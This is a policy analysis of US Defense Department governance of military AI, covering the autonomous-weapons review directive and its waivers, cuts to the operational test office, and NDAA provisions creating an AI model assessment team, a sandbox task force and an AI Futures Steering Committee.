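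A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, but it must be a specific one, such as a single formation of enemy tanks. A drone launched to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds is autonomous, because it selects the targets itself.

US policy does not prohibit such weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Senior officials must approve them, with four exceptions:

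- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects such as missiles;
- supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming a drone.

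An article in War on the Rocks argues that base and ship defences have existed for decades and that ordinary reviews already keep them safe. The argument is reasonable when applied to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, since its crew may have only seconds to react and few civilians are likely to be nearby.

The review also starts fairly late. "Formal development" begins only after engineers have finished a preliminary design, so a team can experiment with an autonomous weapon before then without approval under the directive. "Fielding" means operational use, however the department bought the weapon, so even a prototype needs the second review before a unit uses it in war.

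The service or agency that owns the weapon has to submit it for review. If it considers the weapon exempt, it is supposed to record why, and it can ask a working group for advice. The under secretary for policy oversees the process, but nobody has a specific duty to look for weapons wrongly classed as exempt.

### Who approves, and what they check

The two reviews have slightly different approvers and ask for different evidence:

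| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers | Policy under secretary, research chief, Vice Chairman | Policy under secretary, acquisition under secretary, Vice Chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
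| AI ethics | Plans exist for following the department's principles | The weapon's use of AI will follow the principles |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

All three senior officials must agree, so any one of them can block a weapon. The review also gives the department's five ethical principles for AI more force than they have elsewhere, because an autonomous weapon shouldn't be approved unless all three have confirmed that it follows them. A Navy programme manager may be able to neglect the principles in a maintenance tool.

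Michael, the research chief, may be inclined to approve weapons before development because he is pushing for speed. But the policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman can still refuse, and Michael has no vote in the review before fielding.

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the officials who approve autonomous weapons. Its members come from the under secretaries' offices, the general counsel, the CDAO, the test office and the Joint Staff. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that the group gathers the information senior leaders need and puts "the paper package together". The CDAO and the test office can raise problems in the group but have no vote.

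Outsiders don't know how often the officials have used this power, and there is little public evidence of how strict the review is. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) took this to mean that either nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified or every such weapon had received a waiver. It could not establish whether any weapon had gone through the review since. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department also stayed quiet about its reviews after the 2023 update. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June 2026 the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

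### What "human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule is that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. For example, an officer could send a drone to hunt missile launchers along a stretch of coast, and the drone could choose one and attack it an hour later.

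The rule therefore does not require a human "in the loop", usually meaning a person who approves each attack. A department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is accurate only if launching the drone counts.

The main limit after launch is that a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from the operator. Operators also need controls they can understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and a way to switch it off.

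The directive does not define "appropriate". Some flexibility makes sense, since supervision that is adequate for shooting down missiles at sea would be far too little for an attack in a city. But without a definition, two sets of officials could reach opposite decisions on the same drone and both reasonably claim to have followed the directive.

### Waivers and reports to Congress

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole.

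A waiver removes the need for the three officials' approval and for the checks they would have made, but separate rules still require the services to test their weapons, train operators and carry out legal reviews. For example, the Army would still have to test a drone that it fielded under a waiver without the approval of the under secretary for policy.

It makes sense to allow waivers because an enemy might introduce a new kind of drone during a war, and troops could die while officials prepared the paperwork for a review. But commanders describe many of their needs as urgent, and Hegseth has told the whole department to treat delay as the greater danger. A Deputy Secretary who agrees with him could grant many waivers without violating the directive.

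Congress has responded by asking for more information. Basumallik and colleagues describe three requirements, each in a different NDAA:

| Act | What the department must tell the defence committees |
|---|---|
| FY2024 | Any change to the directive, with reasons, in a briefing within 30 days |
| FY2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any with waivers, in yearly reports until the end of 2029 |
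| FY2026, section 1061 | Each waiver, in writing, within 30 days |

A section 1061 notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, though the department can attach a classified annex. Members of Congress can therefore find out about a waiver within weeks rather than waiting for the yearly report. But the notice comes after the decision, so troops could already be using the weapon.

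Basumallik and colleagues also identify a gap in section 1061, which does not require a second notice if the department extends a waiver beyond its original estimate. Waivers from earlier years might not appear in the yearly reports either. They suggest that Congress require a notice of each extension and regular updates on waivers that have no end date. This would take little work, since the department would only have to report what it had already decided.

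### The revision due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. The White House text also requires a yearly review to keep up with AI and make sure that new systems "respect the chain of command".

There was no public sign of a new version by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the date, or it may have finished the update without announcing it. The FY2024 requirement covers a briefing to Congress but not a public statement, so the defence committees could know about an unannounced version.

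Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that 90 days was enough. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire. He also warned that an accident could lead other countries to restrict American use of their bases and airspace, and that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an accident. Horowitz, who helped write the current version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that it can adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His role in writing it may make him more confident in it, but commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own troops.

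Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command gives the department a practical reason to revise the directive. Special Operations Command is the only combatant command the directive lists among the organisations that must submit weapons for review. If the new command develops its own drones, the department should add it to the list, or it may be unclear who has to submit them.

### Two committee drafts for FY2027

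Congress could also settle some of these questions by law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the FY2027 NDAA on 5 June 2026, the day Trump signed his memorandum. The bill would give the department a year to update its policy. The department would write the new policy itself, but would have to preserve commanders' responsibility for the use of force and include a way to identify who authorises, supervises and can end each use.

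The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version five days later and wrote many of the rules itself, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes. Its text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It would turn the existing senior review into law and set standards for testing. Autonomous weapons would also need:

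- a way for operators to supervise them, intervene and end an attack;
- a fail-safe that returns them to manual control;
- records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

The department would have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Senate draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand goes further and would ban AI from nuclear targeting too. The committee nonetheless supports autonomous weapons. Its draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and would order the creation of a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

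The Senate draft would stop a Deputy Secretary from abolishing the senior review. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes it more concrete with a list of required features, but it doesn't establish how much judgment is enough. It also doesn't directly address the Deputy Secretary's waiver. Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the waiver would survive, and Congress ought to decide that openly rather than leave it to the department's lawyers.

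They also worry that detailed rules could soon be out of date, and suggest a sunset of one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, similarly predicted to NOTUS that any AI policy could be outdated within six months. The House approach avoids this problem but relies on the department to write strict rules for itself.

The Arms Control Association thought it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions, and the final text could differ a lot from both drafts. Negotiations may well have continued into December, since Vincent reported that on 30 November the planners of the Autonomous Warfare Command were still waiting for legislation.

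### The operational test office

Operational testing checks whether a weapon that satisfies its designers would also work in combat. Troops use it in realistic conditions, ideally against people who are trying to defeat it. Live-fire testing examines how much damage weapons do and how well vehicles and their crews survive a hit.

The services run most of these tests, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees them. The director's office approves the test plans and judges the results for the largest weapons programmes and others on its oversight list. Under Directive 3000.09, it also sets standards for testing autonomous weapons, collecting data once troops have them, and retesting them after software changes. Retesting is especially important for AI because an update can change how a weapon behaves without any change to its hardware.

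An Army programme manager with a deadline has a reason to prefer an easy test. The office's independence matters because its testers don't work for the Army and so have less to lose by asking for a hard one.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. He cut it from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, removed all but one of its senior executives and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office had grown back to 45 posts by September 2025.

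Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year and promised to improve the "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" of the armed forces. In a November 2025 speech about buying weapons, he argued more broadly, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the department should accept more failed purchases so that troops are less likely to go without what they need. That can be a good trade when a contract is small or a design is experimental, but it is a weaker argument for cutting operational testing, which is how the department finds out what could go wrong in operations.

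### What GAO found in June 2026

A Senate report called for GAO to examine the effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, concluded that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025, down from 265 the year before. Some had finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight. The cuts to the office therefore don't explain the whole drop, but the list had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years.

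The workload per person still rose, from about two programmes for each civilian post to nearly four, using the figure of 45 posts. This measure is rough because some of those posts are administrative and the office also has military staff.

The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more work, sometimes in fields they didn't know. Defense News reports particular gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. This is worrying for autonomous weapons because jamming can cut a drone off from its operator and leave its software to carry on alone. The office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies, although it opened new units for cyber and space. A halt in work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

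The staff worried most that weapons would reach troops with undocumented problems. GAO found a higher risk of this but no confirmed case. Much of its evidence comes from staff who had just seen many colleagues lose their jobs and may have been inclined to see the worst. But the staffing figures support their concern, and the lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring when fewer people are looking for problems.

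Another concern was the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for buying weapons. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route, even though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand that work. Staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. New drones are well suited to this route. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic tests for them, but without the office's oversight a service may be left to evaluate its own weapons.

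GAO asked whether Congress should write the faster route into the office's legal authority, restore the rank of its deputy directors and give it its own store of test data, but made no formal recommendations. Congress had already ordered the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation, but the office missed the deadline and had still not reported by May 2026.

The Senate's FY2027 draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. Yet the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress adds this duty, it will also have to provide the staff and money.

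### AI that neither check reaches

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. It excludes cyber tools, even fully autonomous ones, and unarmed machines such as surveillance drones. It also excludes software that summarises intelligence, plans supply routes or recommends targets for people to approve. The test office can add programmes to its oversight list, so a large software system might get independent testing, but a commercial chatbot on GenAI.mil or a tool one unit built for itself almost certainly won't.

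The most serious gap in senior review is software that recommends targets. The US military used AI models, reportedly including Anthropic's Claude, to help identify targets in the war with Iran. Early in the war it mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had listed as a military site, reportedly because its data were out of date. AI's role in that mistake is unclear. But if people made the final decisions, as the department maintains, the software needed no senior review.

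The same gap can affect weapons. Suppose a program proposes 200 targets and an officer approves each after a few seconds. A missile that then hits one of them is semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target, so it is exempt from senior review. It must still meet the directive's general rules on testing and human judgment, but those rules may not lead anyone to check whether the program's proposed targets were sound.

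*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should explicitly include software that selects targets and commands other weapons. The existing definition depends on what a system does, so it arguably covers such software already, but people tend to apply it to drones and missiles. This matters for the targeting agents that the CDAO plans for Indo-Pacific Command, because an agent that can order a strike by itself should need senior approval even if it is only software.

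The CSIS proposal would not cover software that only makes recommendations. Sending every such program to three of the department's most senior officials would overwhelm them, and many of the programs pose little danger. These programs need a quicker check based on how much harm a mistake could do. Congress has given part of that job to the team that must assess the department's AI models.

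## The team that must assess AI models and the sandbox task force

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the department to create a common way of assessing its AI models. A cross-functional team under the CDAO must do the work. The idea seems to have come from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Its July 2025 bill told the department's AI head to set up such a team, according to Maher's *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI* (2025). ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, says it helped the provision survive the final negotiations between the House and Senate.

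The legal site Lawfare lists section 1533 among the act's safety provisions, but Congress also wanted the team to enable "rapid development or procurement" of models. One framework can serve both aims. For example, if the Navy has tested a translation model properly, the Army can use the results instead of repeating the tests. But the aims conflict when a test finds a fault that takes months to fix.

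### Who sits on the team

Besides the CDAO, who heads it, the team must include representatives of:

- the Chief Information Officer's office;
- the AI chiefs and information chiefs of the military departments;
- the AI chiefs and information chiefs of the combatant commands and the Joint Staff;
- the research chief;
- the chief buying official of each military department.

The three military departments and eleven combatant commands bring the total to about 35 seats. A group that size includes most of the people who will have to use the framework, but it can't easily write a testing standard, so a few members will probably draft it.

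Michael, the research chief, has a representative on the team and is also the boss of the CDAO, who heads it. If the CDAO wanted a strict test that would delay one of Michael's projects, Michael could overrule the CDAO.

Congress did not reserve seats on the team for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation or the general counsel, although the framework has to cover testing and ethics. Both have seats on the Responsible AI Working Council, and the Secretary can add them to the team. Section 1533 provides no money or staff positions. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division could help, but it has too few people for its own work.

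### What the framework must cover

Congress listed the framework's contents in general terms. For a model that predicts which helicopter engines will fail, they could work like this:

| Required content | What it could mean for the engine model |
|---|---|
| Performance standards | The share of failures it must predict, and an acceptable number of false alarms |
| Documentation | A record of how developers built the model |
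| Testing procedures | Trials on engines whose records the developers never saw |
| Ethical compliance | A named person remains responsible for grounding a helicopter |
| Assessment methods and validation periods | A schedule for checking the model again |
| Security | Protection against tampering, and compliance with FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services |
| Use of other agencies' assessments | A procedure for accepting tests that another agency has already run |

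The last item could save the department a lot of work. In the same act, Congress told the intelligence agencies to write testing standards for common uses of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department could accept the agencies' results for a translation model, though it would still need to check how the model handles military jargon.

Congress did not specify which ethical principles apply. The Congressional Research Service takes the phrase to mean the department's own principles. If so, the five principles from 2020 would become part of the legally required assessment.

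The team must also set levels of assessment according to "ultimate use case-based risk", meaning the risk of what people will use a model to do. This is sensible because the same language model can draft a travel policy and summarise intelligence about a missile site, and the second job calls for much stricter testing. The rule will be hard to apply to a general chatbot because users keep finding new things to ask it. The department would have to test the chatbot for its riskiest likely use or restrict what people may do with it.

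### Approval without a clear veto

The team must develop a process for submitting, reviewing and approving military and civilian uses of AI. This is the closest section 1533 comes to creating a power to block a use of AI, because whoever approves uses can presumably refuse them. Congress did not specify who gives approval or whether it must come before a system is used. The team could send risky uses to the CDAO for approval, or let the Army approve its own.

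The section requires the Secretary to assess major systems, but it doesn't require the department to withdraw a system that does badly. ARI's description of the section as a move to "enforce assessment requirements" is therefore too strong.

The Secretary must also name "functional leads", organisations that take charge of AI in a particular field. The Secretary chooses them based on their expertise, their stake in the field and their ability to set standards. A military medical agency, for example, would know better than the CDAO which errors in reading an X-ray are dangerous. The CDAO leads on business systems and gives the whole department guidance on commercial models.

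### A slow timetable

| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the functional leads |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems |
| 30 June 2030 | Choose a successor to the team |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team |

The successor's work must then be the subject of yearly reports to Congress for three years.

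Companies release new frontier models "many times a year", according to Basumallik and colleagues. A company that released one every three months would release about six between the law's enactment and the framework's deadline, and eight before the department had to finish its assessments. Vincent reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil nine months before the framework is due. Hegseth wants the department to deploy new models within 30 days of release, while Congress gave the team more than 17 months to work out how to assess them.

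The comparison is slightly unfair to the team, because an assessment framework can outlast the models it covers. A good test of whether a chatbot invents its sources will still be useful for the next chatbot. The bigger problem with the delay is that the department is adopting models in the meantime without a common test. By 2028 the assessors will be judging tools that a million people already use, and withdrawing one will be much harder than rejecting it at the start.

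Congress also did not explicitly require a second round of assessments. The framework's validation periods could fill that gap. Otherwise the department could assess a model in December 2027, replace it the following March and still meet its legal deadline.

The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the CDAO build a second, much faster framework, with the goal of getting AI systems onto shared platforms within 30 days of public release. It would include security tests, quicker approvals and a register of each version's performance. The CDAO would measure how long approvals take and report to Congress every year on progress towards the 30-day goal.

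The committee named three existing sets of AI requirements that the new framework should fit with. Section 1533 was not one of them, though the list was not exhaustive. It would make sense to run the team's assessment within the 30 days. If the two frameworks stayed separate, the CDAO would have to report on speed every year but on the quality of the assessments only at a few milestones, so it would probably focus more on speed.

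### Which systems escape

The Secretary has to assess only "major" AI systems. Under Congress's definition, a major system meets all three of these conditions:

- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the government rates as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions, such as personnel and administration.

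The definition leaves out systems used only for research, development or testing that nobody has deployed for operational use. The third condition excludes almost nothing, so the other two do most of the sorting. Some invented examples show the result:

| System | Must the Secretary assess it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that 200,000 staff use with sensitive records | Yes | It has many users, and a breach would do serious harm |
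| Software that proposes targets to 40 officers | No | Too few users |
| An AI agent that defends a network under five operators | No | Too few users |
| A drone autopilot that engineers are still testing | No | Not in operational use |
| A phrasebook app with 5,000 users and no link to important systems | Probably not | A breach would do little harm |

A threshold of 500 is low for office software but high for specialist military software. Before GenAI.mil opened, Michael told DefenseScoop that he wanted to give AI tools to as many as three million people, 6,000 times the threshold. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people, and that the exclusions arguably cover the department's own most advanced AI work.

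AI agents make this problem worse because they let fewer people do more. The threshold is based on the number of people who operate a system, so an officer who directs a thousand agents counts as one user, however many people the agents' mistakes could harm.

Congress also left "user" undefined. An analyst who types questions into an AI system is clearly a user, but a general who acts on the system's report may not be. If the Army runs the same model in four programmes with 200 users each, the CDAO could count one system with 800 users or four systems that each fall below the threshold, and a shortage of staff would give it a reason to count four.

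The department needs some cut-off because it can't give every small tool a full assessment. It could still choose to use the framework on smaller systems, since the team has to design it for all the models the department uses. Smaller systems that are weapons may still need senior review under Directive 3000.09. The 40 officers' targeting software is the worrying case because neither check applies to it.

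The House committee's draft would deal with that case separately, by extending the department's policy on autonomous weapons to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, including software for developing targets. It sets no minimum number of users. The department would have to match its testing to the risk and, until the end of 2032, report to Congress twice a year on the systems it had reviewed.

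### How much to leave to the department

Congress set no pass mark for any model. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, because numbers written into law can quickly become outdated and are hard to change. They compare Congress's approach with laws in California and New York that require AI companies to disclose information about their most advanced models. The right pass mark also depends on the task. A program that sorts invoices correctly 95% of the time may save money, but few commanders would accept a 5% error rate in software that distinguishes ambulances from missile launchers.

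Basumallik and colleagues are less satisfied with phrases such as "governance structures" and "ultimate use case-based risk", which Congress did not define. The department could count a new committee or a flow chart as a governance structure. It could judge risk by the harm a mistake would do, the chance of a mistake or the sensitivity of the data, and each measure would rank different systems as the riskiest. Vague terms also make it hard for Congress to tell whether the team is making progress.

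The second argument is stronger, because Congress could have fixed the vagueness without setting numbers. It could have listed factors for the team to consider, such as whether anyone can undo a mistake, and required the department to explain the thresholds it chose. The vagueness matters more because the Secretary, who oversees how his staff interpret the terms, has told them that delay is the greater danger.

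### The sandbox task force

The next section of the act, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025), covers AI sandboxes. An AI sandbox is a secure computing environment, isolated from the systems the department relies on, where people can experiment with AI tools and build or test models. For example, a supply sergeant could use copied records to test how well a model forecasts demand for spare parts, without the risk that a bad forecast would trigger real orders.

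Congress wanted sandboxes to serve everyone from beginners to experts. Basumallik and colleagues praise this because sandboxes are often only for developers, and people need somewhere to try a new tool and fail before they rely on it at work.

The CDAO had to set up a task force on sandboxes by 1 April 2026 and brief the defence committees on its goals by 1 August. The task force closes on 1 January 2030. The CDAO chairs it, and most of its members hold the same posts as members of the model assessment team. It also includes the communications directors of the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, but has no reserved seats for the research chief or the acquisition officials.

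The task force mainly coordinates. It must find out what different users need, list existing sandboxes, match users to them, and use department-wide licences to save money. It must also streamline the process for granting an "authority to operate", a senior official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running a system. Otherwise, each command might have to wait for its own approval to use the same sandbox.

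The inventory should be useful because the department has worked on a sandbox before. Task Force Lima, the CDAO's earlier generative AI group, planned one to give people access to the technology and collect data on its use. The task force's commander, Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo, said people asked him about the sandbox "at least twice a day", according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Generative AI Task Force Releasing New Exploration Tool Soon*.

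Basumallik and colleagues think Congress paid too little attention to how a successful experiment moves from the sandbox into daily use. The model assessment framework could serve as the test for that step, and the CDAO leads both the assessment team and the task force. But Congress did not connect the two, and the framework is due 14 months after the task force was supposed to start. A tool that works in a sandbox may fail on a real network with missing data or an enemy trying to deceive it, so a successful experiment is not enough evidence that the tool is ready for daily use.

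### What is public so far

By early December 2026, the department did not appear to have announced setting up either body. There was also no public record of a draft framework, a list of major systems or a briefing to Congress by either body.

The GenAI.mil Task Force, a 180-day pilot according to Collins (2026), is separate from the sandbox task force that Congress ordered. The policy "sandboxes" that CDAO officials described to GAO are reviews of AI policy, not computing environments.

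Congress did not require public announcements, so the department may have met its deadlines without announcing it. The sandbox briefing had a fixed date, so the defence committees should know whether it took place. The model assessment team is harder to check because its first briefing is due 30 days after the department sets it up. If the department never set it up, no briefing is overdue. The sandbox task force does not have to brief Congress again after its first briefing, even though it could run for more than three years. Committee members could ask when each body first met, and publishing the answer would reveal nothing secret.

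## The AI Futures Steering Committee

The model assessment team deals with AI that the department already uses or might buy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a separate body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, to prepare the department for advanced AI that nobody has built yet, up to and including AGI. The committee's findings are due in a public report by 31 January 2027.

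### From Rounds's bill to the defence act

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced the original proposal, *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 31 July 2025. It would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. Rounds was the bill's only named sponsor. He and Senator Manchin had earlier proposed the 2023 provision that put the CDAO's Governing Council into law.

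The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee, and the legislation tracker congress.wiki records no later step. Sponsors of such bills often hope to get the text into the NDAA instead, and Rounds largely succeeded. On 7 December 2025 House and Senate negotiators released a compromise NDAA that included the steering committee under a new name. The NDAA became law on 18 December.

It is harder to say who else wanted the committee or whether anyone resisted it. DefenseScoop's news report on the compromise, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, names no supporters or opponents. The differences between the bill and the law are better evidence, since they show that Congress kept Rounds's committee almost intact but changed what it has to study.

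People who want the department to plan for AGI often point to China. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a former Pentagon official argued that Chinese models had matched recent American ones at a tenth of the cost, and that Beijing wants dominance in AI as the basis for a new international order. Rounds evidently shared some of this concern, since two of the five duties in his bill were about adversaries.

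Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or what form it will take, but the department already makes decisions that depend on guesses about both. A ship it orders this year may still be in service in the 2060s, and a lieutenant who joins now could be commanding a brigade in twenty years, with whatever AI exists by then. A committee of generals and under secretaries would also be guessing, but it can make the guesses explicit, so that the Army and the Navy don't plan for different futures without noticing.

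### What changed between the bill and the law

The members, co-chairs, report and end date are the same in both texts. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Rounds's bill | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" | None |
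| Policy | No separate duty | A policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones |
| Forecasting | The "current trajectory" towards AGI | The "forecasted trajectory", over several time horizons |
| Adversaries | Their progress towards AGI | Their use of AI in general, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical |
| Human control | Not mentioned | An assessment of commanders' oversight and people's ability to override AI |
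| Resources | Needs, including loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Partnerships with companies | Ways to adopt AGI through them | Not mentioned |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Most of these changes shifted the emphasis from acquiring AGI to controlling it. Rounds wanted a strategy for the department's "adoption" of AGI, including guardrails, whereas Congress asked for a strategy for "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight". Whoever made the changes seems to have wanted a more cautious committee than Rounds had proposed.

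Rounds's definition of AGI would have been hard to apply, because it covered any system with the "potential" to match human intelligence, and people could argue for years about a model's potential. Congress instead made the committee responsible for "advanced" AI, including AGI, so its members can't avoid a difficult system by deciding that it isn't quite AGI. But Congress defined neither "advanced" nor AGI, and the committee will need a working definition of AGI to make a forecast. Without one, two members who agree about the technology could predict AGI by 2028 and by 2045 because they mean different things by the term.

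Rounds also wanted the committee to consider unusual ways of paying for AGI. With a purchase commitment, the department might promise to buy a certain amount of computing, and a company could borrow against that promise to build a data centre. With a loan guarantee, the government would repay the lender if the company could not. Congress dropped these examples without publicly explaining why. Negotiators may have thought that a planning committee shouldn't design subsidies for AI companies, or that the work belonged to the department's Office of Strategic Capital, which already runs a pilot programme of financial assistance. The committee could still recommend loans, since the law requires it to estimate how much funding AI will need and does not limit the sources.

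### The six duties

In plain words, the committee has to:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI that is more advanced than anything in existence, and for reducing its risks.
2. Forecast how AI and related technologies could lead to AGI.
3. Assess where adversaries are heading with military AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Study how advanced AI would affect the department's networks, doctrine, training and budgets, and the commanders who would depend on it.
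5. Write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to defend against it.

The policy may be the hardest of these to write because it covers technology that does not exist yet. One workable approach is to base the rules on what a system can do. For example, the committee could require any model that can break into protected networks without human help to run on isolated computers until testers have examined it. The rule would apply to any company's model, and nobody would have to predict when such a model will appear.

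Congress did not specify the date for deciding which systems count as "existing", though the committee could do so. If the comparison is with systems that existed in December 2025, when the act became law, some models released since then probably qualify. If it is with whatever systems exist at the time, the policy would stop applying to each system on the day it was released, which is when the department would need the policy.

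For its forecast, the committee has to look at a mixed list of technologies:

- frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day;
- world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change;
- the algorithms behind AI agents;
- neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain;
- uses of cognitive science in designing AI;
- the infrastructure that future AI would need;
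- new kinds of microchip.

Infrastructure is probably the most useful item for planning, because data centres and power supplies take years to build and officials can count them. Neuromorphic computing is much more speculative. Requiring several time horizons makes sense because different decisions depend on each. A two-year forecast could affect which networks the department secures first, while a fifteen-year forecast might affect how many pilots it trains.

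The strategy and the study of operational effects both concern "advanced or general purpose" AI, which arguably already includes chatbots that draft memos and summarise intelligence. In both tasks, the committee could therefore examine the tools on GenAI.mil as well as systems that may be years away.

The strategy must also cover "mission command", the military practice in which a commander states what to achieve and leaves subordinates to work out how. AI could strain this practice. If a brigade's AI agent drafted an attack plan in four minutes and revised it every time the enemy moved, the commander would formally remain in charge but might be approving plans that nobody on the staff had had time to understand. The committee must assess such problems and whether people could override the system through technical controls, rules or procedures.

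Congress asked the department for guardrails that maintain "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". It did not order the department to build an override into its systems. The phrase "to the extent practical" makes sense for missile defence, where there is little time to decide, but a department in a hurry may also find human decisions impractical in much slower situations, such as choosing next week's targets.

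The assessment of adversaries' plans should help the department predict what they will do, for example whether a rival is likely to let AI direct its submarines. The threat analysis should then lead to countermeasures, such as ways to deceive a rival's targeting software or protect American networks from AI-run attacks.

The committee has no power of its own to approve a system, stop a project or move money. Congress made it responsible for "formulating" a policy and "developing" a strategy, but neither binds a military service, such as the Navy, until someone with authority over that service adopts it. The Deputy Secretary, who is one of the co-chairs, can do that with a memo, so the committee's influence depends heavily on whether its co-chairs agree with what it produces.

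### Who sits on it

Congress named 13 members by their posts:

- the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman, who are the co-chairs;
- the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau;
- the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, and the comptroller;
- the CDAO.

Seven of the committee's 13 members are senior officers. The services' second-ranking officers are a sensible choice because they strongly influence their services' training, equipment and budgets. If the committee concludes that every Army headquarters needs staff who can check an AI agent's plans, the Army's vice chief can begin arranging it. The comptroller can tell the committee early whether money is available.

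Congress did not name the Under Secretary for Policy to the committee, which is surprising because the committee's first duty is to write a policy. The Under Secretary also has a vote on autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, where the central question is how much human judgment to require. The committee has to consider much the same question for advanced AI.

The general counsel and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation have no reserved seats either. Without the test office, the committee may find it harder to tell which of its proposed safeguards can be checked. The committee must study the department's networks, but it has no reserved seat for the Chief Information Officer, or for the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, even though it must also study training.

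Congress gave the combatant commanders no seat either, though it asked twice for an assessment of how AI will affect "commanders of operational commands." The Vice Chairman can pass on their views, but has never run Indo-Pacific Command with the AI agents that the CDAO is now building for it.

The Secretary can easily fill these gaps by adding representatives of the military departments and any other part of the Defense Department. The list passed from Rounds's bill into law unchanged, so Congress may have wanted to name only a few people who control forces and money, and leave Hegseth to choose the rest. Real discussion is much easier in a committee of 13 than in the model assessment team, which has about 35 seats.

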